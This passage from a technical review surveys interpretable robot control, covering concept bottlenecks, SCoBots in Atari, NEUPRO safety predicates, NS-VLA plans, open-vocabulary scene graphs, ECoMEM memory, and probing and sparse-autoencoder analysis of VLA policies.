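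The way the researchers found the concept to edit also limits the result. They started from the correct skill, searched the tree for the nearest path leading to it, and edited the concept where it split from the original path. This is a good way to debug a known mistake, but someone who didn't know the right skill would have had to find the fault in the list of values, where 0.555 looks fine. The paper gives one example for each task and doesn't count how often a single true correction repairs or spoils a decision. That count matters because true corrections often made concept bottleneck models worse at some point in the bird experiments.

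The concept values may also contain leakage. Training minimizes L_concept + λL_skill, where L_concept is the error against GPT-5.1's labels and L_skill is the error of a simple classifier that predicts the skill from the concept values. The second term favors values that help predict the right skill, whether or not they describe the concept better. Wen and colleagues varied λ and used the best tree depth for each setting. On coffee, the completion rate rose from 44.0% with λ at 0 to 80.4% with λ at 1. On cola, it fell from 95.3% with λ at 0.05 to 75.1% with λ at 1. They suggest that strong skill training can "over-distort the concept space".

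The improvement on coffee may have occurred because the skill labels compensated for mistakes in GPT-5.1's labels, or because leakage increased. Measuring concept accuracy at each setting would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper evaluates the concepts only through the decisions they lead to. Retraining the tree on rounded values would show how much it relies on small differences such as the one between 0.555 and 0.578.

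### A Pong player that followed the wrong paddle

An earlier experiment with video games tested faithful use more thoroughly. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. Each agent starts from a list of objects and their positions, which fixed formulas turn into named relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play using these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree.

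In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The SCoBot won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21, compared with 16.4 for an ordinary network trained on the screen images. But its decision tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then noticed that the game's built-in opponent always follows the ball with a short delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated, so an agent could play well by copying its opponent.

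To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the ordinary networks dropped to the level of random play. Heat maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seemed sensible and did not reveal the problem. The researchers knew what to test because they could read the SCoBot's tree, and the test showed that the ordinary networks had the same weakness.

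The repair was also easy to describe. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both versions of the game. This edit changes which concepts the agent may use and requires retraining, whereas the microwave edit in ConceptTree changed one value for one decision.

SCoBots avoid the hardest part of robot perception because a program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. The researchers also simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents that used a neural network rather than a tree still learned about as well as they had with exact positions, except in Kangaroo. But replacing the memory reader with a detector trained on unlabeled images lowered the scores. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), builds the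 whole agent with components of this kind, again for Atari games.

### Safety rules over learned predicates

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, describe NEUPRO, which checks camera images against safety rules written by experts. The rules use first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. In simplified form, one of them might be:

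unsafe(X) if holding(robot, X) and sharp(X) and close(X, person)

The named properties and relations, such as "holding" and "close", are called predicates. The object detector Grounding DINO finds the objects in the image, and a small network gives each statement about them a truth value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the values within a rule, so if holding(robot, scissors) is 0.9, sharp(scissors) is 1 and close(scissors, person) is 0.8, the scissors are unsafe to degree 0.72. If the rule applies to several objects, the program takes approximately the highest result.

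Like other neurosymbolic predictors, NEUPRO learns its predicates mainly from labels on the final result, which here is whether each image satisfies each rule. This makes it vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts. For example, if the robot in the training images was always holding the scissors when they were close to a person, NEUPRO could swap the meanings of "holding" and "close" without changing any rule's result.

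Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on seven tasks with images of real robots, and its accuracy ranged from 92% to 100%. Ordinary classifiers, trained separately for each task to label images as safe or unsafe, scored between 79% and 98%. The largest gap was on the "near" task (99% against 79%), and both scored 96% on "cabinet". These results are better evidence than ConceptTree's that using named concepts need not reduce accuracy, because here the black-box classifiers had also been trained on the tasks. On all the tasks together, NEUPRO scored 92%. Two small vision-language models scored 44% and 55%, and putting the rules in their prompts raised the first to 48% and left the second unchanged.

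The direct test of the predicates was small, covering eight predicates with five images each. NEUPRO did better on it than the vision-language models. A second experiment is more informative about shortcuts. The researchers reused predicates from one task in another, and accuracy remained high. If the predicates had exchanged meanings, this would tend to cause errors in the new task, as it did when the ambulance reused a car's concepts.

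In a further test, a hard object above a laptop counted as unsafe and a soft one as safe. NEUPRO classified every image correctly, while one of the vision-language models labeled nearly every image safe. NEUPRO relied on background knowledge about which objects are hard rather than judging hardness from the image, so it can miss the danger if that knowledge lacks an object's properties.

The readable part of NEUPRO starts after object detection and ends with the safety verdict. The paper shows one explanation of an unsafe scene, in which the robot holds scissors close to a person. If Grounding DINO, the object detector, misses the scissors, NEUPRO has no statement about them, the rule can't apply, and the record looks just like that of a safe scene. In these experiments NEUPRO classified still images, and no robot stopped or changed course because of its output. The paper also doesn't test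 what happens when someone corrects a predicate.

### Readable programs and plans

Other systems let people read the steps a robot follows, but still represent most of the scene as unnamed vectors. An early example, *Enhancing Interpretability and Interactivity in Robot Manipulation* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2022), translates instructions worded like speech into short programs. For "grasp the soda in front of the white book", the program would select the books, keep the white one, find the objects in front of it, keep the soda and grasp it. Neural networks decide which objects match words such as "white" or "in front of", and a person can check which objects were selected at each step.

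The programs can also detect some faulty requests. If the instruction mentions "the soda" and there are two, the step that requires exactly one object fails, and the robot asks the user which one to take. An end-to-end policy would generally reach for an object without asking.

Tziafas and Kasaei used the program records to sort the robot's failures by cause. The robot failed in 39 of 200 simulated trials. They attributed 20 failures to perception, 13 to the grasp and 5 to a wrong program. Complicated instructions in crowded scenes caused almost half of all failures, mostly because objects hid one another. On a real robot, 3 of 12 trials failed, two because of perception and one because of a wrong program. The records made the failures auditable in practice, although the researchers were examining their own system and knew what each instruction meant.

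*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in March, puts a symbolic plan above an end-to-end policy. Its current version uses a fixed grammar to split the instruction into steps. "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes "pick up the black bowl", "place the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet" and "close the bottom drawer of the cabinet". A pointer marks the current step and can only move forward. The policy receives the camera images, the full instruction and the current step, and outputs the arm's movements.

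A small classifier decides when to advance the pointer, subject to checks on the gripper. A picking step can end only when the gripper is closing and something is holding its fingers apart. A placing step can end only after the gripper has held something and opened again. These checks confirm that the robot has grasped an object, but not which one, so if it picks up a mug instead of the black bowl, the pointer still advances to "place the black bowl".

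Zhu and colleagues tested NS-VLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with five demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on average, compared with 71.2% for VLA-Adapter, the end-to-end policy it builds on. The advantage was largest on the long tasks, where NS-VLA reached 42.0% and no other policy they compared exceeded 30%. On a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40. Plans probably matter less when demonstrations are plentiful, because end-to-end policies then do very well on LIBERO. *S²-VLA* (2026) reports an average of 98.2%. With full training data, the March version of NS-VLA scored 98.6% and VLA-Adapter 97.3%, according to Zhu and colleagues.

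Not all of the gain comes from the plan. On the LIBERO tasks that test spatial relations, NS-VLA beat VLA-Adapter by six points even though every plan there has a single step. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two systems are identical in that case, so the difference must come from something else, such as the extra practice NS-VLA gets after learning from demonstrations. On the long tasks, that practice raised success from 28.2% to 40.6%. The real arm gained 20 points both on simple picking and on tasks that combine picking and placing.

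The experiments also suggest that the robot relies only partly on its readable plan. Removing the component that builds and tracks the plan lowered success on the long tasks only from 40.6% to 38.0%. The steps seem to help mainly during training, when the policy learns each kind of step from many tasks at once. In one case study, rewording the bowl instruction produced a plan with just two steps, picking and placing, but the robot still completed the task, which includes closing the drawer. It presumably used the full instruction. An investigator with only the plan would find no step that explains why the drawer closed.

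The pointer is only roughly accurate. 68.2% of its advances matched progress in the simulator, either at the time or shortly afterwards, compared with 23.2% without the gripper checks. At the end of an episode, the pointer was within one step of the true stage 87.4% of the time, but the plans have only two to four steps. The robot has no named concepts more detailed than the current step, such as the bowl's position or whether the drawer is open.

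### Which transparency tests the researchers ran

In the table, "by design" means the system's structure guarantees the property, and "examples" means the paper shows selected cases without counting successes and failures.

| System | Correct grounding | Faithful use | Editability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptTree | Not measured separately | By design, but with possible leakage | Examples, one per task | Asserted, with examples |
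| SCoBots | Supplied by game memory | Tested by hiding the opponent | Tested by deleting an object and retraining | Not tested |
| NEUPRO | Tested on a few images and by transfer | By design for the verdict, untested for actions | Not tested | One example |
| Grasping programs | Tested | By design up to the grasp | Example of a user's clarification | Tested by sorting failures |
| NS-VLA | Tested for the pointer | Partly tested by removing the plan | Not tested | Pointer only roughly accurate |

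The table leaves out readability because all five systems produce output in words people can read, and none of the papers measures how well people understand it. Wen and colleagues come closest by counting the comparisons in each decision.

ConceptTree's tree takes only the concept values as input, so it can't also rely on the image, as a mixed design can. This "by design" guarantee is a real strength, but it applies only to the stored numbers, and the microwave example shows that a number may not match its concept's name. The Pong experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers derived a prediction from the named relation, changed the game and found that the agent behaved as predicted. A similar test for ConceptTree would remove the bread from the microwave, leave everything else in place and check whether only the bread concepts changed.

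These systems also work with small vocabularies that their designers fitted to the tasks. GPT-5.4 received the correct skill sequence before it proposed ConceptTree's concepts. NEUPRO can't detect a danger unless someone has written a rule for it. Delfosse and colleagues note that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man must find its way through a maze, which their lists of objects don't describe. In one of Tziafas and Kasaei's trials, the robot failed because the user's instruction contained the word "between", a relation missing from its vocabulary.

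## Robots that keep a map or memory of named objects

Most systems that choose actions from named concepts, such as ConceptTree, check a short list of facts against the current camera image. A household robot also needs facts about things it can't currently see, such as which cupboard holds the cups or how many spoonfuls of sugar it has already added. Some robots therefore keep a lasting record, either a map of a building with descriptions of the objects in it or a memory of what has happened during a task. These records can cover far more than ConceptTree's lists, but they contain many more facts that could be wrong.

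### Building an open-vocabulary scene graph

Early scene graphs could only use object names from a fixed list. An open-vocabulary scene graph can describe an object with any word or phrase. Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, built one from colour and depth images taken at known camera positions. Their program works in five steps:

1. **Segment.** Segment Anything, a network that outlines regions without naming them, divides each image into candidate objects. The depth readings turn each outline into a cloud of 3D points, and CLIP converts the pixels inside it into a feature vector.
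2. **Merge views.** The program compares each new region with objects on the map that overlap it in space. It adds two scores between 0 and 1, the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of the object's points and the similarity of the two feature vectors. If the best total is above 1.1, the region joins that object. Otherwise it becomes a new object.
3. **Describe.** A vision-language model, LLaVA, captions the ten best views of each object, and GPT-4 condenses the ten captions into one.
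4. **Add relations.** The program links objects whose bounding boxes overlap and drops redundant links. GPT-4 receives the captions and positions of each linked pair and writes a relation such as "a on b".
5. **Query.** The program writes out the list of objects as text. A language model picks the one that best fits a request, and the navigation or grasping software receives its position.

Suppose the camera captures a mug from a second angle, 60% of the new points lie close to the old ones, and the feature similarity is 0.9. These add up to 1.5 (0.6 + 0.9), so the program merges the two views. If someone had moved the mug to the other end of the table between the two views, the new points would not overlap the old ones, and the program would add a second mug.

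In step 4, GPT-4 works out the relation from two captions and two sets of coordinates, without an image, so if LLaVA has labelled a lamp as a vase, GPT-4 will treat it as a vase. Newer systems use images for this step. In *Beyond Isolated Objects* (2026), the program links objects that touch or are close neighbours and finds an image that shows both. A vision-language model then describes the relation in both directions, for example "person sits on chair" and "chair supports person".

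Written descriptions help with indirect requests. Gu and colleagues asked for something to temporarily secure a broken zipper. CLIP similarity matched the request to a backpack, while a language model given the objects' captions chose a roll of tape. In tests in a real laboratory, the language model found a suitable object for all 30 requests. CLIP matching succeeded on all ten plain descriptions, four of the ten requests for an object with a certain use, and none of the ten requests that ruled something out, such as "something to drink other than soda".

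However, the explanations need careful reading because they can mix information from the map with GPT-4's general knowledge. When a user wanted a paperweight, GPT-4 chose a ceramic vase because of "its small size and assumed weight". The map stores sizes but no weights, so only the size came from the map.

### How often the maps are right

Gu and colleagues had people check the maps of seven rooms from Replica, a collection of realistic digital indoor scenes. An entry counted as correct if at least two of three raters agreed with it. On average, 71% of the object descriptions and 88% of the relations were correct. Most of the wrong descriptions came from LLaVA. These figures don't count objects missing from the map, and the system sometimes missed small or thin ones.

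Object descriptions have improved since then. *VIZOR* (Madhavaram, Sengar and colleagues, 2026) used the same rating method and reported that 88% of descriptions were correct with GPT-4o as the captioning model, but only 65% with a smaller Llama model. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from better vision-language models.

The accuracy of relations has fallen to 67% in *VIZOR*, but the comparison is not quite fair because *VIZOR* attempts many more relations (276 per scene on average) and harder ones. It defines "left of" and "in front of" by the direction each object faces, which works for a chair but not for a round table. In a separate check, 241 of 638 relations involving symmetrical objects were wrong. *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning* (2025) reports similar figures for maps built from single views, with 74% of objects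 and 67% of relations correct.

Properties are harder still to get right. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Oberacker, Deitersen and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model and a language model to attach open-ended properties to objects in two apartments. In a human check, 60% of the materials, 57% of the colours and 16% of the affordances (what an object can be used for) were correct. Overall accuracy was 61%, but this includes 228 object labels that the researchers counted as correct without checking. Without those, 1,429 of 2,549 relations were correct, or 56%. The check was also lenient when the detector misidentified an object. If the detector had called some other object a toilet, "made of ceramic" still counted as correct because it is true of toilets.

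Automatic scoring takes less effort but can accept looser matches. *OP3DSG* (2026) counts an object as found if it overlaps the true object at all and the true label is among the K labels closest in meaning to the predicted one. Shared tests are also scarce. According to *OpenSplatGraph* (2026), ConceptGraphs is still the only method of this kind with a public benchmark on Replica for finding objects from a description.

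*3D Scene Graphs*, a survey of the field by Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), identifies a more basic gap. Most researchers measure map quality and the robot's success separately, often on different datasets, so they rarely find out how much a wrong entry changes what the robot does.

### When many facts have to be right at once

As in the sudoku puzzles, one misread fact can spoil a whole plan. If a plan relies on 20 independent facts and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

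Even a simple statement such as "the mug is on the desk" requires the map to describe the mug, the desk and the relation between them correctly. Assuming independent errors, the chance that all three are correct is 44% at the average rates for ConceptGraphs (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88) and 52% at those for *VIZOR* (0.88 × 0.88 × 0.67).

Real errors are not independent. Rotondi and colleagues describe how early mistakes spread to later steps. For example, if the program splits a cup into two regions, the cup can end up as two objects, each with its own caption and relations. When errors cluster like this, more scenes are completely right than the formula predicts, and the remaining scenes contain several errors each. If all 20 facts were always right or wrong together, the chance of getting them all right would be 95%. On average, one fact in 20 is wrong whether or not the errors cluster.

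Looking at an object several times can make the robot's record of it more accurate. If a fact is right in 95% of views and the robot takes the majority of three independent views, it gets that fact right 99.3% of the time, and gets all of 20 such facts right 86% of the time. But a detector that mistakes a vase for a cup from one angle may well do so from the next, and then voting won't correct the error.

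A robot can also rely on fewer facts. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to pick out the objects that an instruction mentions, and the robot tracks only those. In 64 trials with a real arm, the program failed to outline an object correctly in four, and it never lost track of an object after outlining it. With a short list of distinctive objects, such as a plush pineapple and a bowl, most failures came from the controller rather than from perception.

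### Planning with a fixed ontology

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied what a planner can do if the map has no errors. It took its facts from existing annotations of five buildings and assumed the planner had complete information. Its ontology is a fixed list of the types and relations a program may use, with rules about how they connect. Every type and relation in it has an exact counterpart in the planner, so nothing has to be translated between the map and the plan.

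*ECoMEM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites KnowRob, a knowledge system for household robots that Tenorth and Beetz presented in 2009, as an earlier example of giving robots a structured store of lasting knowledge. OntoPlan adds language models that interpret the instruction, look up the relevant facts and state the goal formally. An ordinary planning program then finds the actions to reach it.

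The ontology's rules derive facts that nobody entered. For example, if the robot is carrying a cup, a rule places the cup in whatever room the robot is in. In one building, the rules expanded 2,908 stored facts to 19,394. The rules would derive false facts from wrong entries just as readily. If 5% of the stored facts were wrong, there would be about 145 errors before the rules added any more.

OntoPlan succeeded in 89% of 150 simulated tasks, such as washing a T-shirt and putting it back on the bed. SayPlan, in which a language model writes the plan from parts of a scene graph, succeeded in 27%, and DELTA, in which a language model prepares the problem for a planner, in 13%. The planning stage contributed most of the gain. Success fell to 31% when a language model wrote the action sequence instead. When the language model received the whole map as text instead of looking up facts, success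 stayed at 87%, but the computation required rose steeply in large buildings. Even with an error-free map, most of OntoPlan's failures came from matching a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place.

A fixed vocabulary also makes it easier to notice that something is missing. Nam and colleagues gave OntoPlan ten impossible requests, such as fetching a skateboard from a house without one, and it asked for clarification on nine. On ten ambiguous requests, it reached the goal eight times when a person answered its questions, but only once when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. The other two methods couldn't ask questions, so these tests don't show how well they would have used the answers.

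Like ConceptTree's decision tree, OntoPlan's planner receives only named facts, so its plans depend on those facts by design. But Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan without cameras or a physical robot. Someone also has to add new kinds of facts by hand. If the ontology lacked a relation for how full a cup is, for example, they would have to add one to both the ontology and the planner's description of its actions.

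### A written memory for an end-to-end policy

Liu and colleagues attach named facts to a VLA policy rather than to a planner. Such policies usually act on the current camera images and the instruction, which is not enough for a task like pressing a button three times. The scene may look identical after the first press and the third, but the robot should stop only after the third.

Their system, ECoMEM, divides the work between two components:

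- The Writer, which stays fixed while the policy trains, turns camera images and robot measurements into records. INSIDE(s2, s1), for example, means that object s2 is inside container s1. Each record has a truth value (true, false or unknown), a status (tentative, confirmed or stale), a time and the supporting evidence.
- The Reader, a small network that learns together with the policy, turns each record into one vector. The policy receives these vectors along with the images and the instruction.

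The Writer combines several kinds of evidence. To record that the robot has put a block on a tray, it checks that the gripper closed at the block, lifted and carried something, and opened over the tray. Four rules then govern the memory:

1. A state needs accumulated evidence before the Writer confirms it, and failing to detect an object does not count as evidence against it. A hidden object keeps its last known location.
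2. The Writer records each event once, however many frames show it.
3. A count is the number of distinct recorded events.
4. Progress compares the counts with the goal, and a step in an ordered task counts only after the steps it depends on.

For the first rule, the Writer keeps a running score L for each state. In slightly simplified form, the update is

L_new = 2^(−Δ/h) · L_old + δ · Σ w·s,

where Δ is the time since the last update, h is a half-life, δ is the duration of the new evidence, and each source of evidence adds a score s between −1 and 1 with weight w. L measures log-odds, so a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%. After one half-life without new evidence, the score falls to 2, or 88%. Confirming a state takes a higher score than keeping it, which stops a record from flickering between values. When the support becomes too weak, the state returns to "unknown".

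Liu and colleagues tested ECoMEM on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. ECoMEM succeeded in 82.4% of attempts on average, compared with 44.5% for the next best policy, which stores features from past video frames, and 17.9% for the same VLA policy without memory. People scored 90.5%. ECoMEM did best of the robot policies on 15 tasks. On the other task, in which objects are briefly highlighted, a system that stores whole images scored eight points higher.

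The Writer's records were also accurate. Liu and colleagues checked eight kinds of record against the simulator's own data on 95 videos, and 88% to 100% were correct, depending on the kind. A vision-language model trained to extract the same facts did about as well on current states and simple counts, but it got at most 12% of the ordered sequences right, compared with 100% for the Writer.

The vocabulary closely suits this benchmark and includes concepts that few household tasks need, such as a clockwise route around the left side of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried two new tasks on a real arm. The first, moving a cup back and forth between two plates a requested number of times, needed no new concepts. The second, scooping and pouring beans, needed one to check that the scoop contains beans, so that an empty scoop doesn't count. ECoMEM succeeded in 68 of 79 trials, and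 the policy without memory in 5 of 58.

That large difference shows that the robot needs some kind of memory to count. Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy with another kind of memory on the real arm, so we can't tell from this result whether the memory has to consist of named facts. The RoboMME results are better evidence on this point, although the systems there also differ in other ways.

### What the policy does with the records

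ECoMEM's records are readable, but the way the policy uses them is learned. The Reader receives a relation such as "inside" as a code number, not as a word, and learns from the training actions what vector to produce for it. The policy also receives the camera images, so ECoMEM is a mixed design, a = π(c, x), and the policy could in principle ignore the records.

The policy clearly uses these records. Liu and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed but replaced specific search phrases such as "a green cube" with "an object", so that many records referred to the wrong thing. On a task that requires remembering where a hidden object is, the share of correctly recorded locations fell from 98% to 20%, and the success rate fell from 86% to 24%. On a task that requires repeating a pattern in order, the success rate fell from 72% to 2%.

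This shows that the policy depends on the records, but not that it uses them the way a human reader would expect. Liu and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded but not where it went when it failed, so their results don't show whether the arm went to the right when the record placed the cube there.

Another of their experiments suggests that the policy may not behave as someone reading the memory would expect. They kept all the relevant records and added records for concepts that the task didn't need. A person could ignore the extra records, but success fell from 84% to 42% on one task and from 64% to 8% on another. The policy had not learned to ignore them, so adding even a true fact to the memory can disrupt the robot.

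A proper test of faithful use and editability would change one stored fact at a time, leave the images unchanged, and compare the robot's next action with a prediction written down beforehand.

| Edit to the memory | Expected action |
|---|---|
| Move the hidden cube's recorded location from the left cover to the right one | The arm reaches for the right cover |
| Delete one of three recorded button presses | The arm presses the button once more |
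| Lower the confidence of a correct location slightly | No change |
| Add a true record about an object the task doesn't involve | No change |

The researchers would then report how often the action matched the prediction. They would have to edit every copy of a fact, since ECoMEM can store a location in both an object's record and a goal's record. They should also include cases where the images contradict the edited record, to find out whether the policy follows the images or the record. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report such an experiment.

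Qian and colleagues' robot keeps a graph of objects, storing each one's appearance vector, the box around it in the image and its 3D position. The system uses names to find the objects but doesn't pass them to the controller, and the graph has no written relations such as "inside". In one task, the arm had to put a pineapple in a bowl that left the camera's view when the arm lifted the fruit. The researchers attribute the robot's success to its memory of where the bowl was. But versions that stored no 3D positions, or no positions at all, placed the pineapple about equally well, so the controller may not have needed the positions, the only part of its memory that a person could easily read. On longer simulated tasks, however, removing the positions sharply reduced success.

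Even without such tests, an investigator could use ECoMEM's log to help locate an error. If the robot stopped after two scoops instead of three, a recorded count of three would suggest that the Writer had miscounted, while a count of two would suggest that the policy had stopped too early. Liu and colleagues list their 11 failed real-robot trials only as failures or timeouts, so it is unclear how many involved each kind of error.

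### Doubt and outdated facts

Most scene graphs store only a single best guess, according to Rotondi and colleagues. In ConceptGraphs, an object's description sometimes includes uncertainty, as in "a white, floral-patterned vase (or possibly a ceramic bowl)". A language model can take that into account, but a planner that needs one object type can't. When an object has several plausible fronts, *VIZOR* picks the one that points toward the centre of the room. The finished graph doesn't show that "left of" is less certain for a round table than for an armchair. ECoMEM's "unknown" and "tentative" values are more informative, though Liu and colleagues don't test whether the policy acts more cautiously when it receives them.

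Stored facts also go out of date while the robot's camera is pointed elsewhere. Qian and colleagues' system assumes that an object out of view has not moved. ECoMEM also keeps a hidden object's last location, which is right if the robot's arm is blocking the camera but wrong if someone has taken the object away. A robot that instead deletes from memory whatever it fails to detect, as the corridor robot in the work on anchoring eventually does, will lose track of objects that are still there.

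When Gu and colleagues' robot didn't find a shirt at its mapped location, a language model suggested looking in the laundry bag next. Rotondi and colleagues propose that the map should store a range of likely places, instead of one position, for things that move often. A record that a mug is usually in the kitchen or the office stays true for longer than one that puts it on a particular desk.

### Cloth, liquids and forces

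An open vocabulary lets a robot label an object with any phrase, but the phrase may not contain what the robot needs for its next movement. A map can describe an object as "a crumpled blue towel" and give its centre and bounding box. Folding the towel also requires knowing where the corners are and which layer is on top, and no short description covers that. Rotondi and colleagues note that scene graphs require separate objects with clear boundaries, which even clutter and built-in furniture don't provide.

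An object's name conveys what objects of that kind are usually like. In one of Gu and colleagues' demonstrations, objects blocked every path to the goal. From the captions alone, a language model correctly identified a curtain the robot could drive through, a basketball it could push aside, and bricks and an iron dumbbell it should avoid. The same method would fail for a cardboard box, which might be empty or full of books.

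ECoMEM reduces liquids, loose materials and contact to yes-or-no facts. For example, it records whether the scoop holds beans but not how many, and whether the gripper is touching something but not how hard. The policy has to learn the rest from images and demonstrations. In a peg-insertion task, the memory supplied the correct side and end point, but the robot succeeded in only 41% of attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to imprecise movement.

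Rotondi and colleagues suggest storing a compact, unnamed representation of each object and turning parts of it into words only when a task requires them. This would improve coverage, but a person reading the graph would again find only part of what the robot had stored. A stored word could also add information that the camera can't provide. In their example, a metal bottle looks the same full or empty, but if the robot filled it earlier and stored the state "full", a VLA policy could grip it harder and keep it upright. The survey presents this as a future possibility, and the best way to connect such a graph to a VLA policy is still an open question.

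## Reading concepts out of end-to-end robot policies

ECoMEM's designers chose in advance which facts the robot would store. Other researchers train an end-to-end policy without such a list, then search its internal activations for named facts. If the search succeeds, engineers can keep the policy's accuracy and coverage and still check whether it represented the cup as near the table's edge.

Engineers can inspect an end-to-end policy more thoroughly than the term "black box" suggests. They can record every number the network computes, run it again on the same images, and change any number to test its effect on the arm. They also don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. If an accident shows that a wet tablecloth mattered, they can look for wetness in the activations, whereas a robot with a fixed concept list would have recorded it only if wetness was on the list. VLA policies are also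 built from models trained on text and images, so they may already represent many things that people have names for.

### Four tools

π0.5 is a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone, a vision-language model, turns the camera images and the instruction into vectors. A smaller 18-layer network, the action expert, uses the backbone's output to produce 50 consecutive movements at a time, refining them from random noise in ten steps. Inside the expert, each movement has its own vector of 1,024 numbers, which every layer updates. These numbers are the activations, written h below.

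A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named fact from the activations h. Engineers record h while the camera views many cups, label each frame, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive only when the cup is near the edge. Suppose h had only two numbers, about (3, 1) for cups near the edge and (1, 3) for cups in the middle. With weights (1, −1) and b = 0, the probe would give about +2 and −2, so it would be right every time. This would show that the activations contain the fact, but not that the later layers use it.

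Steering tests whether changing a policy's activations for a concept changes the robot's behavior as expected. For example, if the activations are (1, 3) for a cup in the middle and (3, 1) for a cup near the edge, adding (2, −2) turns the first pattern into the second. If the arm then pushes the cup inward, although the image hasn't changed, the edit has had the expected effect.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate concepts without labels. It expands h into a much longer list of features z, keeps only the k largest, and rebuilds the activations from those:

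z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

Training adjusts W and b to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. For π0.5, z might have 8,192 entries, of which 64 are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, so that a person can name it by looking at when it is active.

In activation injection, engineers record the activations h while the robot does one task, then replace all of h with the recorded values while the robot does another. If the robot's behaviour changes, the replaced activations must carry information that affects it.

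### Words inside a policy

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to match individual units with words. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the activations whenever it is active. Because the model originally produced text, the calculation that turns its final activations into words can also turn each unit's vector into a ranked list of words. A unit whose list starts with "fast" and "quick" is presumably related to speed.

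They sampled ten units from each layer of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, and looked for lists in which at least 4 of the top 30 entries shared a pattern. Such lists were about as common as in the vision-language model π0 was built from, even though robot training rewards only movements.

They then tested whether a unit's words predict its effect on the robot's behavior, using OpenVLA, an open-source policy, on ten simulated tasks. They hand-picked 10 or 20 units whose words concerned speed and held their activity at a fixed level. The gripper moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. Units associated with "up" shifted the gripper by an average of 0.086 when they came from late layers, but only 0.007 when they came from early ones.

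This is good evidence that some names assigned after training match effects on the robot. But "fast" and "up" describe how the arm moves, and steering them doesn't show whether the policy represents a cup's location in an equally usable way. Other work comes closer to perception. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that Molinari and colleagues used probes to find structure resembling a model of the world in OpenVLA, and that Swann and colleagues steered SAE features on a real robot to change which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction.

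### Features that change when the gripper closes

SAE features don't come with names, and a robot's output is a stream of movements, which gives fewer clues to a feature's meaning than text does. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, therefore tied features to events in the robot's behaviour:

1. A program marks the points needed to approximate the gripper's path with straight lines. Many of them fall at moments such as a grasp or a release.
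2. It groups similar moments from different attempts at the same task, based on the image, the arm's state and how far the task has progressed.
3. It scores every feature by how closely its activity follows a spike or a step around these moments.
4. The researchers switch off the highest-scoring features one at a time and measure how often the robot still succeeds.

On OpenVLA, switching off one of the top five features lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off randomly chosen features made no difference (68.7%), and switching off features chosen for high activity alone lowered success only to about 64%. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped indicate its importance.

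The method worked less well on π0.5. Switching off single features in the backbone had almost no effect. In the action expert, switching off almost any high-scoring feature reduced success to near zero, whichever scoring method had selected it. Such a drop shows that the policy depends on the feature but is little evidence of what the feature represents. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, the chosen features also mattered about as much for other tasks as for the tasks on which they had scored highly, so they probably help move the arm in general.

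Gentler edits gave more specific results. Jin and colleagues screened six features on each of two bowl-placing tasks. On each task, they found one that made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres, with no failed attempts at that setting. One of these two features came from the random comparison group and had not been selected by event score. When a real arm was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer made the gripper stop farther from the correct ones. Jin and colleagues cannot yet reliably control which colour the arm approaches.

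### Damage from inserting an autoencoder

An SAE describes the policy's activations well only if the policy still works when the rebuilt activations ĥ replace the originals. Jin and colleagues tested this at four layers of OpenVLA. The SAEs reproduced between 91% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero or almost zero at three of the layers and to 35% at the last. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven choices from 256 values, so a small error can change a choice to the wrong value, and these errors build up. π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, kept at least 95% success in the same test.

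Grant and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE across five policies. One processes the vector for each planned movement separately, and the other processes the average of those vectors. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated tasks.

| Policy | Without SAE | SAE on each vector | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
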